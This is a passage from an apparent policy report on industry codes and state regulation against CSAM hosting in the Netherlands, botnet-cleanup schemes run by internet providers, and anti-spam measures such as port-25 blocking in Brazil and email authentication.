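### How an average can fall while firms improve

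The researchers' explanation is that the companies under government pressure improved, while other companies replaced them as the main hosts. For example, if the government pressures host A but ignores host B, A might persuade its most troublesome customers to leave, and some of them might move to B.

| | Year 1: notices | Year 1: removed in a day | Year 2: notices | Year 2: removed in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
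| Host A (pressed) | 600 | 570 (95%) | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Host B (pressed) | 300 | 240 (80%) | 150 | 135 (90%) |
| Host C (not pressed) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| All hosts | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 500 | 214 (43%) |

A and B, the two hosts under pressure, both improved and C got no worse, but the average removal rate fell from 82% to 43% because C's share of the notices rose from a tenth to three fifths. Statisticians call this a composition effect. Applying the second year's rates to the first year's notices removes this effect. A would have removed 588 of its 600, B 270 of its 300 and C 10 of its 100, a total of 868 in 1,000. With the mix of hosts held constant, the average therefore rose by five points, from 82% to 87%.

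The fall was nonetheless real. In the second year 286 addresses were still online after a day, up from 180 in the first, even though the number of notices had halved. A policy can improve every company it affects and still leave more illegal images online, if the material moves to hosts that ignore notices. The adjusted figure is the right one for judging the companies under pressure, though the plain average is closer to what matters to the children in the pictures.

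The real figures fit this explanation only in part.

| Host | Share of Dutch CSAM addresses, 2022 | Removed within 24 hours, 2021–22 check | Removed within 24 hours, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amarutu Technology | 51% | about as low as in 2022 | 4% |
| KnownSRV | 18% | 83% | 58% |
| Telegram Messenger (unrelated to the chat app) | 12% | 6% | 87% |
| HostSlim | 8% | 38% | 96% |
| NFOrce | 3% | 100% | 78% |

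Amarutu matches it well. It had hosted almost no CSAM before 2022, and Lone and colleagues suggest that it lacked experience or had not yet attracted the government's attention. KnownSRV does not match, because it was already known as the second-largest host since 2020, and it got worse. Its customers may be part of the reason. One website on its servers removed all 106 of its sampled addresses within a day, while others did almost nothing. Hosts usually pass notices on to the website's owner, and the monitor could not see who deleted an image.

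Telegram Messenger and HostSlim are the best evidence that naming companies works. In March 2022 Lone and colleagues singled out Telegram Messenger for leaving 94% of its addresses online for two days or more. By the end of the year it was removing 87% within one day. But its addresses in the late-2022 sample came from just two websites, so one customer could account for the whole change. HostSlim's improvement is weak evidence for the same reason. Amarutu had scored just as badly in the earlier check and did nothing about it.

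### The case of NFOrce

NFOrce, based in the small Brabant town of Steenbergen, was the most prominent host in the monitor. In 2021 the hotline traced 269,423 illegal addresses to it, 91% of the Dutch total. Yet in that winter's check NFOrce fully met the code's standard, getting every sampled address removed within 24 hours.

This was possible because the images were on picture-sharing sites owned by NFOrce's customers. The site owners deleted images quickly when the hotline told them to, but they could not stop strangers from uploading more. A 24-hour norm covers how fast a company responds to reports and does not limit how many images are uploaded.

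Late in 2021 NFOrce asked those customers to leave. The number of addresses that the hotline traced to it had fallen to zero by January 2022, and the total for 2022 was 1,559. Lone and colleagues thought it unlikely that any of this would have happened without the public-private initiative. NFOrce confirmed that it had made the decision, but the timing fits only loosely. The minister named companies in October 2020, and the number of addresses at NFOrce rose by a quarter between 2020 and 2021 before it fell. Legislation was also on the way, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity.

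The Dutch total fell from about 295,000 addresses in 2021 to about 60,000 in 2022. Some of the material may have moved to other Dutch hosts, whose combined count rose from about 25,600 to 58,900, but that increase equals only an eighth of what NFOrce lost. The websites that left NFOrce moved abroad, some to countries without a hotline, where removal is slower or does not happen at all.

The change may have done harm in the case of those websites, because their owners had been deleting images within a day in the Netherlands and now had less reason to. But losing a fast and reliable host raises costs for image-sharing sites that attract abusers, and some may have closed. The figures cannot settle whether the change did harm, because the monitor stops tracking material as soon as it leaves the country.

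### What the monitor could not see

Like the IWF's totals, the monitor's counts depend on where hotlines look. Most reports reached the Dutch hotline from abroad, mainly from the Canadian and British hotlines, which search the web with automated crawlers. In March 2020 the Canadian hotline left INHOPE and began sending its own notices to Dutch hosts, and these notices never entered the monitor's data. When the minister's deadline began to run three months later, the number of addresses seemed to fall. Lone and colleagues attribute a major part of that trend to changes in the supply of reports. The number rose again in 2021, even though hosts were doing more than before.

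Crawlers may also favour sites where they have found CSAM before. If the images move, the crawlers can keep searching the old sites for a while, so the count falls even if there is no less CSAM online. That could explain part of the low total in 2022, when none of the ten worst websites of 2021 remained in the top ten. In December 2022 the monthly count jumped back to about 20,000.

The hotline's procedures added smaller distortions. It sent notices immediately to a "green list" of cooperative websites but investigated other sites first, and some of their images disappeared in the meantime. This made cooperative sites look slightly worse than they were. A system fault in early 2022 forced the researchers to drop 6% of that year's addresses. Some websites ran identical copies with several hosts, and the monitor assigned each address to whichever host answered at the time.

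NFOrce disputed its result for late 2022, saying its logs showed that every image was gone within 24 hours. Nineteen of the 20 addresses that staff had found online after a day belonged to one website, and NFOrce thought the staff's browsers might have displayed stored copies. On the remaining page, it said, the site had replaced the deleted video with a random one and indicated this only in fine print. The researchers reported this explanation next to their own figure of 78%. Such disputes matter more when the penalty is publication of a company's percentage.

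The hotline offers a free service that compares uploaded images with hashes of known CSAM, and some hosts pressed their customers to use it. The list of users is confidential, so nobody outside the hotline, including the researchers, can tell whether the service reduced CSAM uploads.

### The 2024 Act

In ministerial answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government presented new legislation as the final piece of self-regulation. The Act took effect on 1 July 2024 and gives the Authority for Online Terrorist and Child Sexual Abuse Material (ATKM) powers over any host that is established in the Netherlands or stores child sexual abuse material there. These powers apply even if the company has not joined the code or is registered abroad.

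The ATKM can order a host to take all reasonable steps to disable access to specified material within at most 12 hours, under the text in the Bulletin of Acts and Decrees (2024). If it cannot address the order to a host, it can send the order to a communication service provider instead. A host that disobeys faces penalty payments if it continues to do nothing, or a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

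The Dutch Act does not require hosts to look for CSAM. The Digital Services Act forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store, so the Dutch minister could only point to voluntary scanning. Britain has left the EU and can require more, and Ofcom has set scanning rules for platforms.

The Act also made naming a legal penalty by allowing the ATKM to publish its fines and penalty orders. That provision came into force only on 25 April 2026, the day after the official gazette, the Staatsblad, published *Besluit bestuursrechtelijke aanpak online kinderpornografisch materiaal* (2026). Until then, the regulator had gone almost two years without the one sanction that the university had been using since 2020. Decisions remain on the authority's website for three years. The government argued that publication would encourage compliance and also carried a degree of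 disgrace.

### The 2026 version of the code

In July 2026 the industry replaced the code with a new version. *Gedragscodes tegen online misbruik krijgen DSA-update* (Van der Beek, 2026) reports that four industry organisations wrote it and will revise it every year, with help from EU and Dutch subsidies. Hosts must now acknowledge a notice, assess it and remove manifestly illegal content within one working day. If the assessment is difficult, they may take up to five working days but must explain why.

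The CSAM addendum is stricter, according to the English text in *Code of Conduct for Notice-and-Take-Down* (2026) from BIT, a Dutch internet company. Hosts accept the hotline's judgement without examining the images themselves and remove them within 24 hours, including at weekends. The hotline contacts the host first, whereas other complainants should normally start with the person who posted the content.

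The standard notice now warns that if the material is still up after 24 hours, the hotline will inform the regulator, the ATKM, which can order its removal and impose penalties. A host that cooperates never deals with the ATKM, but one that ignores the hotline can expect an order to remove the material within 12 hours. The code has become a form of co-regulation, because the state steps in when a host misses the deadline the companies set themselves.

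A companion code on network abuse addresses the weakness that NFOrce's case exposed. Under it, hosts should verify who their customers are, even when they pay in cryptocurrency, and suspend or drop those who break the rules repeatedly. The code does not specify what a host owes the public when a legitimate customer cannot keep abusers away, or how to stop such a customer from moving to a less careful host.

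### Did the law reach the firms the code had missed?

The Act covers hosts such as Amarutu whether or not they support the code, but there is little evidence so far of its effect in practice. In October 2025 a member of parliament asked the justice minister whether the rules were adequate. The minister's reply that December, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Diederik van Dijk (SGP)* (2025), lists the ATKM's powers and the positive effects the government expected, but gives no figures for orders, fines or penalty payments. The authority could not yet publish its sanctions under the Act, so it may have imposed some that the reply does not mention.

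The ATKM took over the TU Delft monitor in 2024. The government expects the ATKM to use the data to choose which hosts to pursue, which would direct enforcement at the companies that did not improve after being publicly named. A regulator has good reasons to keep its targets confidential, but if it stops publishing company results regularly, hosts that are only slow to act will lose a reason to improve.

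The only later removal figure covers January to October 2024, when hosts dealt with about 59% of the hotline's notices adequately and within 24 hours. That is better than the 40% of late 2022 and worse than the 87% of the year before, but the three figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier two come from samples that overrepresented small hosts. Only four months of the 2024 period fell under the Act. The minister told parliament that almost all hosts cooperate well and that small ones sometimes miss the deadline. That description is generous, because hosts left about four in ten notices unanswered or answered them late, six years after the industry had agreed on the norm.

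The government was not satisfied with its powers. By June 2025 it had completed a first study of further measures against "bad hosters", companies that persistently respond late or not at all. A fine of 10% of turnover may have little effect on a small company, and it may be hard to collect if the owners are abroad.

In 2026 the most visible action came from the police and prosecutors, and it involved NFOrce, a hosting company that the code had reached long before. NFOrce had hosted Motherless, a pornographic website, since at least 2024. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation and took the site offline in May over videos of men raping sleeping women. Offlimits had received about 142 reports that year concerning some 12,000 videos on the site, and 25 of the reports involved children, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). NFOrce's director said the number of complaints showed a need for monitoring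 and removal, not that the site itself was flawed.

The site was back within weeks. The broadcaster NOS then reported that people who worked for Motherless had shared CSAM themselves. The justice minister called this shocking and said he wanted the EU to tighten the Digital Services Act, according to Nieuws.nl's *Van Weel* (2026). On 21 July police raided the hosting company's premises in Steenbergen, Rotterdam and Amsterdam and seized servers that Motherless owned or used. They made no arrests, according to Omroep Brabant's *Invallen bij hostingbedrijf* (2026). Europol's specialists joined in examining the servers.

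The case makes it less clear that pressure had reformed NFOrce. In 2021 the company had parted with customers who deleted images quickly but could not keep abusers out. Less than three years later it was hosting a site whose own staff are now under suspicion. Nobody could have detected this from the monitor's figures for speed and volume, which did not separate sites with careless operators from sites with complicit ones.

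Police have also begun to treat hosts as suspects. In October 2026 they seized dozens of servers in an international investigation of a hosting company that they suspect of complicity in crime, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie neemt servers in beslag bij internationaal onderzoek* (2026). The case is evidence about the policing of hosts in general, not about CSAM. Both seizures relied on criminal investigation, which is slower than a 12-hour order and needs proof of a crime, but lets police physically remove the machines of a company that ignores all other measures.

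## Codes for internet providers against botnets

A hosting company that receives a notice can delete the file, but an internet provider has a harder job when a customer's computer is infected, because the computer belongs to the customer. Criminals link infected computers into botnets, networks that they control without the owners' knowledge, and use them to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic. Since about 2010, providers in several countries have agreed to tell infected customers and help them clean up. A group at Delft University of Technology measured infections in about 60 countries, so there is unusually good data on the outcomes of these agreements.

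### What a provider sees and what it gains

When an infected computer sends spam or contacts the server that controls it, outsiders see only an IP address. Usually only the provider knows which customer was using that address at the time. The provider can write to the customer, offer help by telephone or restrict the connection. ACCAN, the Australian consumer body for communications, describes a restriction called a "walled garden", which limits the customer to essential services until the computer is clean.

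The provider pays for all this, but most of the benefit goes to others, such as banks whose customers don't have their money stolen. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues pointed out in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010) that retail providers compete mainly on price, and that customers have no reliable way to tell a careful provider from a careless one. A warning may also be a false alarm that annoys the customer, and a provider that recommends a cleaning tool may be liable if the tool damages the computer. Providers do have some incentive to act, because one whose customers send a lot of spam may end up on a blocklist, and other customers will then phone to complain that their e-mail isn't arriving. The situation resembles the three-firm example, except that the gains spread across the whole internet rather than one industry.

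### Three designs

Australia's icode took effect in December 2010. The Internet Industry Association, a trade body, wrote it with the government. Providers that joined were to tell customers whose computers were infected and could, as a last resort, slow or quarantine their connections. They already received reports of infected addresses from the communications regulator.

The US Anti-Bot Code followed in 2012. A council of more than 50 experts that reports to the Federal Communications Commission drafted it as a voluntary blueprint, according to iTnews' *US Govt 'iCode' code of conduct approved*. A provider takes part by doing at least one thing in each of five areas: educating customers, detecting infections, notifying customers, helping them clean up, and cooperating with others.

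The Dutch scheme, AbuseHUB, is more a clearing house than a code. The largest Dutch providers had earlier signed a covenant to act against botnets in their own networks. AbuseHUB collects reports of infected computers from many sources, rates their reliability and sends each member the reports about its own network. Each member then applies its own rules on when to contact or quarantine a customer.

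| | icode | US Anti-Bot Code | AbuseHUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 providers by 2012 | 5 providers on the participant list | 9 providers, the .nl registry and the national research network |
| Coverage | About 90% of subscribers | – | Over 90% of the broadband market |
| What a participant does | Informs infected customers, restricts connections if necessary | At least one activity in each of five areas | Receives infection reports and acts on them under its own rules |
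| Role of the state | Helped write it, supplied infection reports | An official advisory council drafted it | A ministry helped pay for it and commissioned the evaluation |

None of the three codes sets a share of infected customers that a provider must contact. Under the American rule, a provider meets the test for notification whether it notifies ten customers a year or ten thousand. Providers seem to have hardly used the icode's toughest measure, blocking customers. John Lindsay, a manager at the provider Internode and a director of the trade body, said in iTnews' *IIA softens approach on botnets* (2012) that he knew of no provider that had blocked anyone. Internode was following up about 800 threats a month, and some providers as many as 18,000. These figures measure activity, and the icode required no other kind of measure.

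### How researchers count infected computers

Nobody has a complete list of infected computers, so researchers look for traces of them. One tool is the spam trap, an internet domain whose e-mail addresses nobody has ever published or used. Any message that arrives there is spam, and in the late 2000s botnets sent 80 to 90% of all spam. A trap catches computers from many botnets at once, but it misses infected computers that don't send spam and undercounts infections at providers that block customers from sending mail directly. Traps have also become less informative because worldwide spam fell from a peak of about 6 trillion messages a month to under 1 trillion by 2012, and criminals put their botnets to other uses.

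The other tool is a sinkhole. Defenders take over the internet addresses that a botnet's computers contact for orders, and record every computer that connects. False alarms are rare, but a sinkhole covers only one botnet out of hundreds, and that botnet is already in decline because its owners have lost control of it.

Both tools record IP addresses, not computers. Computers in a household usually share one address, which makes the count too low, but some providers change their customers' addresses often, which makes it too high. A Dutch customer may keep the same address for months, while a German one typically gets a new address every 24 hours, so a count over a week would make Germany look far worse than it is. The Delft researchers therefore counted addresses over a single day or hour, which misses computers that are switched off but makes comparisons between countries fairer.

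Researchers also divided the number of infected computers by the number of broadband subscribers, since a bigger network has more computers to infect. In 2015 the United States had the eighth-highest number of computers infected with the Conficker worm among 62 countries. Per subscriber it ranked 54th, and only eight countries had lower rates. This correction doesn't work for hosting companies or university networks, which have no comparable subscriber numbers.

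### Similar providers with very different networks

Van Eeten and colleagues (2010) traced 138 million addresses that had contacted a spam trap between 2005 and 2008, and matched them to 200 providers in 40 countries. These providers' networks contained between 63% and 69% of all the addresses worldwide. Fifty of the providers accounted for more than half, and ten for about 30%. This concentration helps anyone writing a code, because free-riding is easier to manage among fifty well-known companies than among thousands of internet providers.

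Providers of similar size differed by as much as a hundredfold in the number of infected computers on their networks. Even within one country, such as Germany or the United States, the gap was tenfold or more. Because providers in the same country work under the same laws and in the same market, van Eeten and colleagues concluded that each has a lot of freedom in how hard it tries to reduce infections. Differences between customers may explain some of the gap. Infections were more common in countries with more pirated software, but the researchers had only national figures for piracy and education, so they couldn't check whether these explained differences between providers in the same country.

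Thirty-four providers were among the 50 with the most infected computers in all four years. Larger providers had slightly fewer infections per customer than smaller ones, although some security researchers had argued that the biggest companies could be careless because nobody would dare to block them. Revenue per customer made no difference. Countries that had joined an international agreement against spam had 12% fewer infections per subscriber, but this result changed direction in one of the statistical models, so it is weak evidence that government effort helps.

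### The AbuseHUB evaluation

*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) is the most complete test of any of these schemes. It uses data from a spam trap and several sinkholes, some with data back to 2011, to compare the Netherlands with other countries, AbuseHUB's members with other Dutch networks, and the members with one another.

On a scale where 1st is the most infected of 60 countries and 60th is the cleanest, Dutch providers ranked between 50th and 60th on every source. Only Finland's providers were consistently better. All six Dutch providers in the comparison performed well, though among AbuseHUB's members the best and worst differed by a factor of ten on some sources.

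It is much harder to say that AbuseHUB caused this. The Dutch ranking hardly moved between 2011 and 2014, but a country near the top has little room to rise. Other countries near the top were improving too, so the Netherlands may have had to clean up infections faster just to keep its position. Infections did fall a little faster there than in comparable countries, but the faster decline began before AbuseHUB started work. The researchers called the evidence on the launch's effect inconclusive and suggested that AbuseHUB was part of an improvement already under way.

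They saw one possible sign of an effect in spam, where Dutch providers moved from 45th in 2011 to 56th in 2015, in a ranking where a higher number is better. But the providers gained eight of those eleven places between 2011 and 2012, well before the baseline measurements of December 2013. The Netherlands as a whole fell from 57th of 62 countries in 2012 to 42nd in 2015. Much of the remaining Dutch spam came from hosting companies' servers, which the ranking of providers leaves out. Spammers may have turned to renting servers because home computers became harder to use, or spammers everywhere may have changed how they worked.

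### What the members' shrinking share implies

The comparison inside the Netherlands is more favourable. In 2010, networks other than the main broadband providers had about 20% of the country's infected computers. In the 2016 evaluation, networks outside AbuseHUB had 39%.

The share of infections outside the members' networks could have risen because infections there increased or because infections in the members' networks fell. Suppose there were 100 infected computers in 2010, 80 of them in the members' networks and 20 elsewhere. If the number elsewhere stayed at 20 and now makes up 39% of the total, the total is 20 ÷ 0.39, or about 51. That leaves 31 in the members' networks, a fall of about 60%. If the number elsewhere had risen to 30, the members' number would have fallen by only about 40%. The evaluation found that infections outside AbuseHUB were roughly level or falling modestly,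 so a fall of 60% or more is the better estimate.

The 39% may even understate the shift. Van Eeten and colleagues also give the average number of infected addresses seen each day in 2015:

| Source | AbuseHUB members | Other Dutch networks | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver's botnet reports | 373 | 323 | 46% |
| Microsoft's sinkholes | 183 | 128 | 41% |
| Conficker | 182 | 218 | 55% |
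| Spam trap | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| ZeroAccess | 44 | 15 | 26% |
| GameOver Zeus | 21 | 17 | 45% |
| Morto | 2 | 2 | 55% |
| Sum | 847 | 855 | 50% |

The sum counts some computers more than once because they appear in several sources. Still, networks outside AbuseHUB had about half the infections by 2015. The 39% comes from a much larger daily total, so it probably includes earlier years.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of AbuseHUB. The 2010 figure came from different data and covered the main broadband providers, which only partly overlap with AbuseHUB's later members. Members and non-members also have different customers. The non-members included smaller broadband companies, mobile operators and hosting companies. One host, NFOrce, had a third of the non-members' infected addresses in Microsoft's data. The researchers were puzzled to find infected addresses at hosting companies,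 because the malware infects ordinary Windows computers. They suggested that some hosts also sold internet access, that some customers ran Windows on rented servers, or that infected home users were routing their traffic through those servers.

Because of the growing share, the evaluation urged the government to approach the most infected non-members directly and to work towards publishing figures on abuse, so that careful companies could stand out from those that benefited from their efforts without contributing. The Dutch authorities later began publicly naming hosts of CSAM.

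### Countries with and without an initiative

The Conficker worm provides an unusually clear test of whether national schemes speed up the cleaning of infected computers. It began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008. Within months, a group of companies and researchers had taken control of most of the internet addresses it used to receive orders, and the criminals behind it eventually abandoned it. After that, the number of infected computers depended mostly on how fast people cleaned or replaced them.

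*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked infections by the Conficker worm in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. In each country, infections rose to a peak, usually around the end of 2010, and then fell by a steady percentage each week. In the median country they fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. The annual fall was about 23% in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest.

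Countries with national initiatives, including Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, were spread across the whole range of cleanup speeds. They did not clean up significantly faster than other countries (p = 0.54, meaning that a difference this large would turn up by chance more than half the time). National conditions mattered much more. A country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy explained 78% of the variation in how badly Conficker hit it, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries, Conficker infections disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista themselves, so infected users were less likely than average to replace their computers.

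Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything. Asghari and colleagues reply that this would itself be a failure of the initiatives, and that the computers were worth cleaning anyway. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, also appeared in the Conficker data. The reply is fair, but the test is less decisive than the p-value suggests, because it included only a handful of countries with initiatives and could easily miss a moderate effect. Several initiatives also began late. The icode took effect around the time of Conficker's peak, and the German centre's organisers said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

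The same study's Dutch figures are more favourable to providers. Retail providers' share of Dutch Conficker infections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, while the share in comparable countries changed little. But the two largest Dutch providers, KPN and Ziggo, were running their own programmes in those years, so those programmes deserve more credit for the early decline than AbuseHUB does.

The AbuseHUB evaluation also compared countries with and without long-standing initiatives. In its 2015 figures, the group without an initiative, which included Britain and Norway, had the cleaner average rank on five of six measures, although the evaluation's text says that countries with long-standing initiatives generally ranked better. The differences were mostly small, and each group had only five or six countries. American providers ranked about as well as Dutch ones in 2015, even though few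 had joined the US code. The United States had already ranked 55th for Conficker in 2011, the year before that code existed.

Finland remains the best evidence for organised cleaning of infected computers. Since 2005, its main providers, telecoms regulator and national computer security team have worked together to notify infected customers, and the country has had low infection rates for years. One country isn't enough to tell which part of the arrangement mattered, but it started earlier than the others and involved a regulator.

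### Too few notices

The German help centre, botfrei, opened in 2010 with government money. It worked with providers to notify infected customers, and offered free cleaning tools and telephone support. Spain and six other European countries later set up similar centres. Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2015) found in *Statistical evaluation of the impact of the Pilot* that countries with a centre did not clean up infections faster than others, whether or not the centre notified providers about them. Most centres were too new to have had much effect, but Germany's had been running for about five years.

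The number of notices offers a simple explanation. Microsoft's data suggested that about 1% of Windows computers were infected at any one time.

| Who sent the notices | Handled or contacted per month | Estimated infected computers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large provider with over 4 million customers (2008) | 1,000 | 40,000–200,000 | 0.5–2.5% |
| The German centre | 4,600 | 290,000 | 1.6% |
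| The Spanish centre, through the provider Telefónica | 1,450 | 126,000 | 1.2% |

At 4,600 a month, the German centre would have needed more than five years to deal with all 290,000 computers, even if no new ones had become infected. The comparison is a little unfair to the centre, because people downloaded its cleaning tools 2.5 million times, about 46,000 a month, and many came to the website without a letter from their provider. The Spanish row compares one company's customers with infections in the whole country. Windows also removes a lot of malware automatically. Even so, each programme was reaching a small fraction of the problem. Van Eeten had already written for the Internet Governance Project in 2010 that even good providers were probably tackling only a fraction of their infected computers.

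Some of the shortfall arose because providers in AbuseHUB at first waited for two independent reports before contacting a customer, to avoid false alarms. An infected computer has less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources at once, so this rule discarded more than 90% of the data. Notices also don't always work. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon became infected again.

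The study of the help centres also found that providers in the same country tended to have similar infection rates, which is hard to reconcile with the tenfold gaps of 2010. Van Eeten and colleagues think that providers watch their competitors and act alike, so a few leading companies could get the rest to follow. If so, a code would need fewer signatories than the free-rider model implies. But shared circumstances could also explain the similar rates. All the Italian providers had about ten times the normal number of GameOver Zeus infections, which could reflect the criminals' choice of victims as much as the providers' habits. The Dutch companies outside AbuseHUB did not obviously follow its members, but many of them weren't in the same business.

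### Why Australia kept its code voluntary

In 2010 the Australian Parliament's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* inquiry recommended that the communications regulator and the industry write a code and register it under the Telecommunications Act. The code would have required providers to tell customers when their IP addresses were linked to infected computers. According to iTnews' *Cybercrime response a win for self-regulation*, providers would also have had to insist on anti-virus software and a firewall before activating a connection.

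The government accepted the idea only "in principle". It would watch how the voluntary code worked for 12 months before considering legal measures. Peter Coroneos, who ran the trade body, argued that regulation was premature because making the code work was in providers' own interest. For the Australian Government's *icode Review*, officials consulted providers and consumer groups, and the communications department commissioned surveys of providers and their customers. iTnews' *Revised icode applied to mobiles* reported that the government left the code voluntary after about 18 months of deliberation.

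The decision was defensible on coverage, since the signatories served about 90% of subscribers, but TPG, the fourth-largest provider, had stayed out. Telstra, which applied the code although it had left the trade body, complained that a voluntary code gave smaller companies no incentive to comply. Under the free-rider model, we would expect that complaint from a large firm that bears the costs. The trade body still ruled out registration. Lindsay called providers that ignored the code "reckless" but wanted it to stay voluntary.

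The government also had little evidence of the icode's results. American observers had criticised its lack of metrics, and Coroneos himself said that the lack of reporting had not helped the icode's case. In the year to June 2015, Australia ranked 52nd for Conficker but 26th for spam among 60 countries, with 60th being the cleanest in both rankings. Without figures for individual providers from before and after 2010, these rankings can't show whether the icode made a difference.

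Another trade body, Communications Alliance, took over the code and published a new edition, *C650:2014 iCode* (2014). The revision extended the code from computers to other devices such as smartphones, but still only encouraged providers to identify infected devices and help customers who had repeated problems. The voluntary code then became an argument for reducing binding regulation. When the regulator wanted to drop a registered code on spam, an official told Computerworld, in an article that CIO Australia carried, that providers did what the spam code required voluntarily anyway and that the iCode now covered some of its obligations.

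The US code never had the coverage that made the Australian government's decision defensible. It listed five providers and set no minimum amount of work in any of the five areas, so regulators had little to enforce and researchers had little to measure.

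## Spam and the rules that mail providers impose on each other

E-mail gives careful internet providers a way to punish careless ones, which none of the botnet codes did. Mail providers are free to refuse messages from networks they distrust, so they can block mail from a network that lets its customers send spam (unrequested bulk messages), whether or not that network has signed a code. This is the private sanction from the three-firm example. The companies that apply it benefit directly, because spam takes up their bandwidth and annoys their users.

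### Blocklists

A blocklist is a published list of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. Its operator runs spam traps and records the addresses that send mail to them. A mail server that uses the list checks the address of each computer that connects to it and refuses those on the list. Because the mail servers do the blocking, the operator's influence depends on how many of them use the list.

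The Composite Blocking List (CBL) included only addresses that behaved like hijacked computers, according to CERT.br (2008), Brazil's computer emergency team. *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Hoepers, Faulhaber and Steding-Jessen, 2017) reports that some foreign networks were much cruder, refusing whole ranges of addresses simply because they were Brazilian. This blocked mail from people who had never sent spam, but it also gave Brazilian providers a reason to reduce spam from their networks.

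### Closing port 25 in Brazil

An e-mail normally goes from the sender's mail program to the sender's mail provider, whose server delivers it to the recipient's server through port 25, a numbered channel that mail servers keep open for one another. An infected home computer can bypass the provider and deliver spam straight to the recipients' servers. To prevent this, customers send their mail to their mail provider through port 587, which requires a password, and internet providers block outgoing traffic on port 25 from home connections. This stops the infected computer from delivering mail itself but does not remove the infection.

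The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which includes representatives of government, companies, researchers and civil society, formed an anti-spam group in 2004. Its technicians set up ten computers that looked like badly protected home machines and collected 525 million messages in 466 days. More than 90% of the spam leaving Brazil originated abroad, mostly in Taiwan and China, and Brazilian computers were only relaying it.

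The technicians thought half a dozen meetings would persuade the telecoms companies to close the port, but it took until 2012. Mail providers first had to move their users to new settings, because anyone still on the old ones would have been unable to send mail once the port closed. The telecoms companies also feared complaints under consumer law. Brazil topped the CBL's ranking in 2009, as it had in late 2008, and the foreign press called it the "King of Spam". In 2010 the telecoms regulator, Anatel, joined an agreement under which telecoms companies would close the port once mail providers had moved 90% of their users. In 2011 the justice ministry's consumer department advised that the change was good for consumers, provided that anyone with a legitimate need could keep the port open.

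Interviewees told Hoepers and colleagues that these two documents gave the companies the confidence to go ahead. Here the state mainly reassured companies about the law rather than threatening them, though the regulator's involvement probably also made it harder for a company to drop out.

| Date | Brazil's rank on the CBL | Brazilian addresses listed | Share of all listed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
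| December 2008 | 1st | 619,160 | 11.75% |
| 2009 | 1st | over 1 million | 17% |
| April 2013 | 18th | under 110,000 | 2% |
| October 2013 | 25th | 62,144 | – |

CGI.br (2013) announced the April 2013 figures four months after the telecoms companies began the final stage of blocking. A worldwide decline in spam can't explain the change, because the whole list hardly shrank. One million addresses at 17% implies a list of about 5.9 million in 2009, and 110,000 at 2% implies about 5.5 million in 2013. At its 2009 share, Brazil would still have had more than 900,000 addresses on the list. Neighbouring countries did worse. *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Hoepers, 2013) reports that in October 2013 Peru, with a far smaller population, had 134,006 listed addresses, and that the CBL counted 2.29% of Peru's network as infected, against 0.06% of Brazil's.

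However, this measure makes the agreement look more effective than it was, because an infected computer behind a closed port 25 can't reach the CBL's traps and drops off the list without anyone having cleaned it. Network operators debated the effect of port blocking on a North American mailing list in 2010. Frankenberger (2010), in *ISP port blocking practice*, accepted that providers saw fewer spam problems after closing the port, but asked whether the spam had disappeared or had only taken another route. Another participant answered that a quarter to a third of the spam reaching his server came directly from the sending computer, so blocking would at least have slowed that part. Ramasubramanian (2010) replied that the infected machines were still there and would move to webmail, social networks or attacks on websites. These accounts are consistent with the Brazilian data, which show that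 direct delivery collapsed but don't measure the total amount of spam.

In later rankings, which measure the amount of spam rather than the number of addresses, Brazil's share is modest for a country of more than 200 million people. The country was the eighth-largest source in 2021, with 2.41% of the world's spam, according to ITPro's *Almost a quarter of all spam emails were sent from Russia in 2021*. It was ninth in 2025, with 1.94%, according to *Spam and phishing in 2025*, an annual review by the security company Kaspersky.

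### Proving who sent a message

Closing port 25 does not stop senders from forging their addresses. The sender's address that a reader sees in an e-mail is as easy to fake as a return address on an envelope, but three standards let the receiving server check it. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature that lets the receiving server check that nobody altered the message on the way.

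SPF and DKIM are not enough, because a fraudster can pass both tests with his own domain while showing the reader a bank's address. To prevent this, DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) has the receiving server check that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the visible one. The visible domain's owner also publishes a policy for mail that fails, which can be to do nothing, put it in the spam folder, or reject it.

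Authentication also has a free-rider problem. Receivers can't reject unauthenticated mail while many honest senders still send it, so those senders have little reason to set up authentication. Researchers who scanned 280.3 million domains found DMARC on only 5.4% of them, according to APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024). Adoption was rising by about 30% a year.

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced rules for anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day. From February 2024 these senders had to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing, and keep spam complaints low. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the limit at 0.3% of messages. At first Google mostly delayed mail that broke the technical rules and returned an error code giving the reason. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025, and that November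 Google stepped up its enforcement, including by rejecting mail outright.

### What the 2024 rules changed

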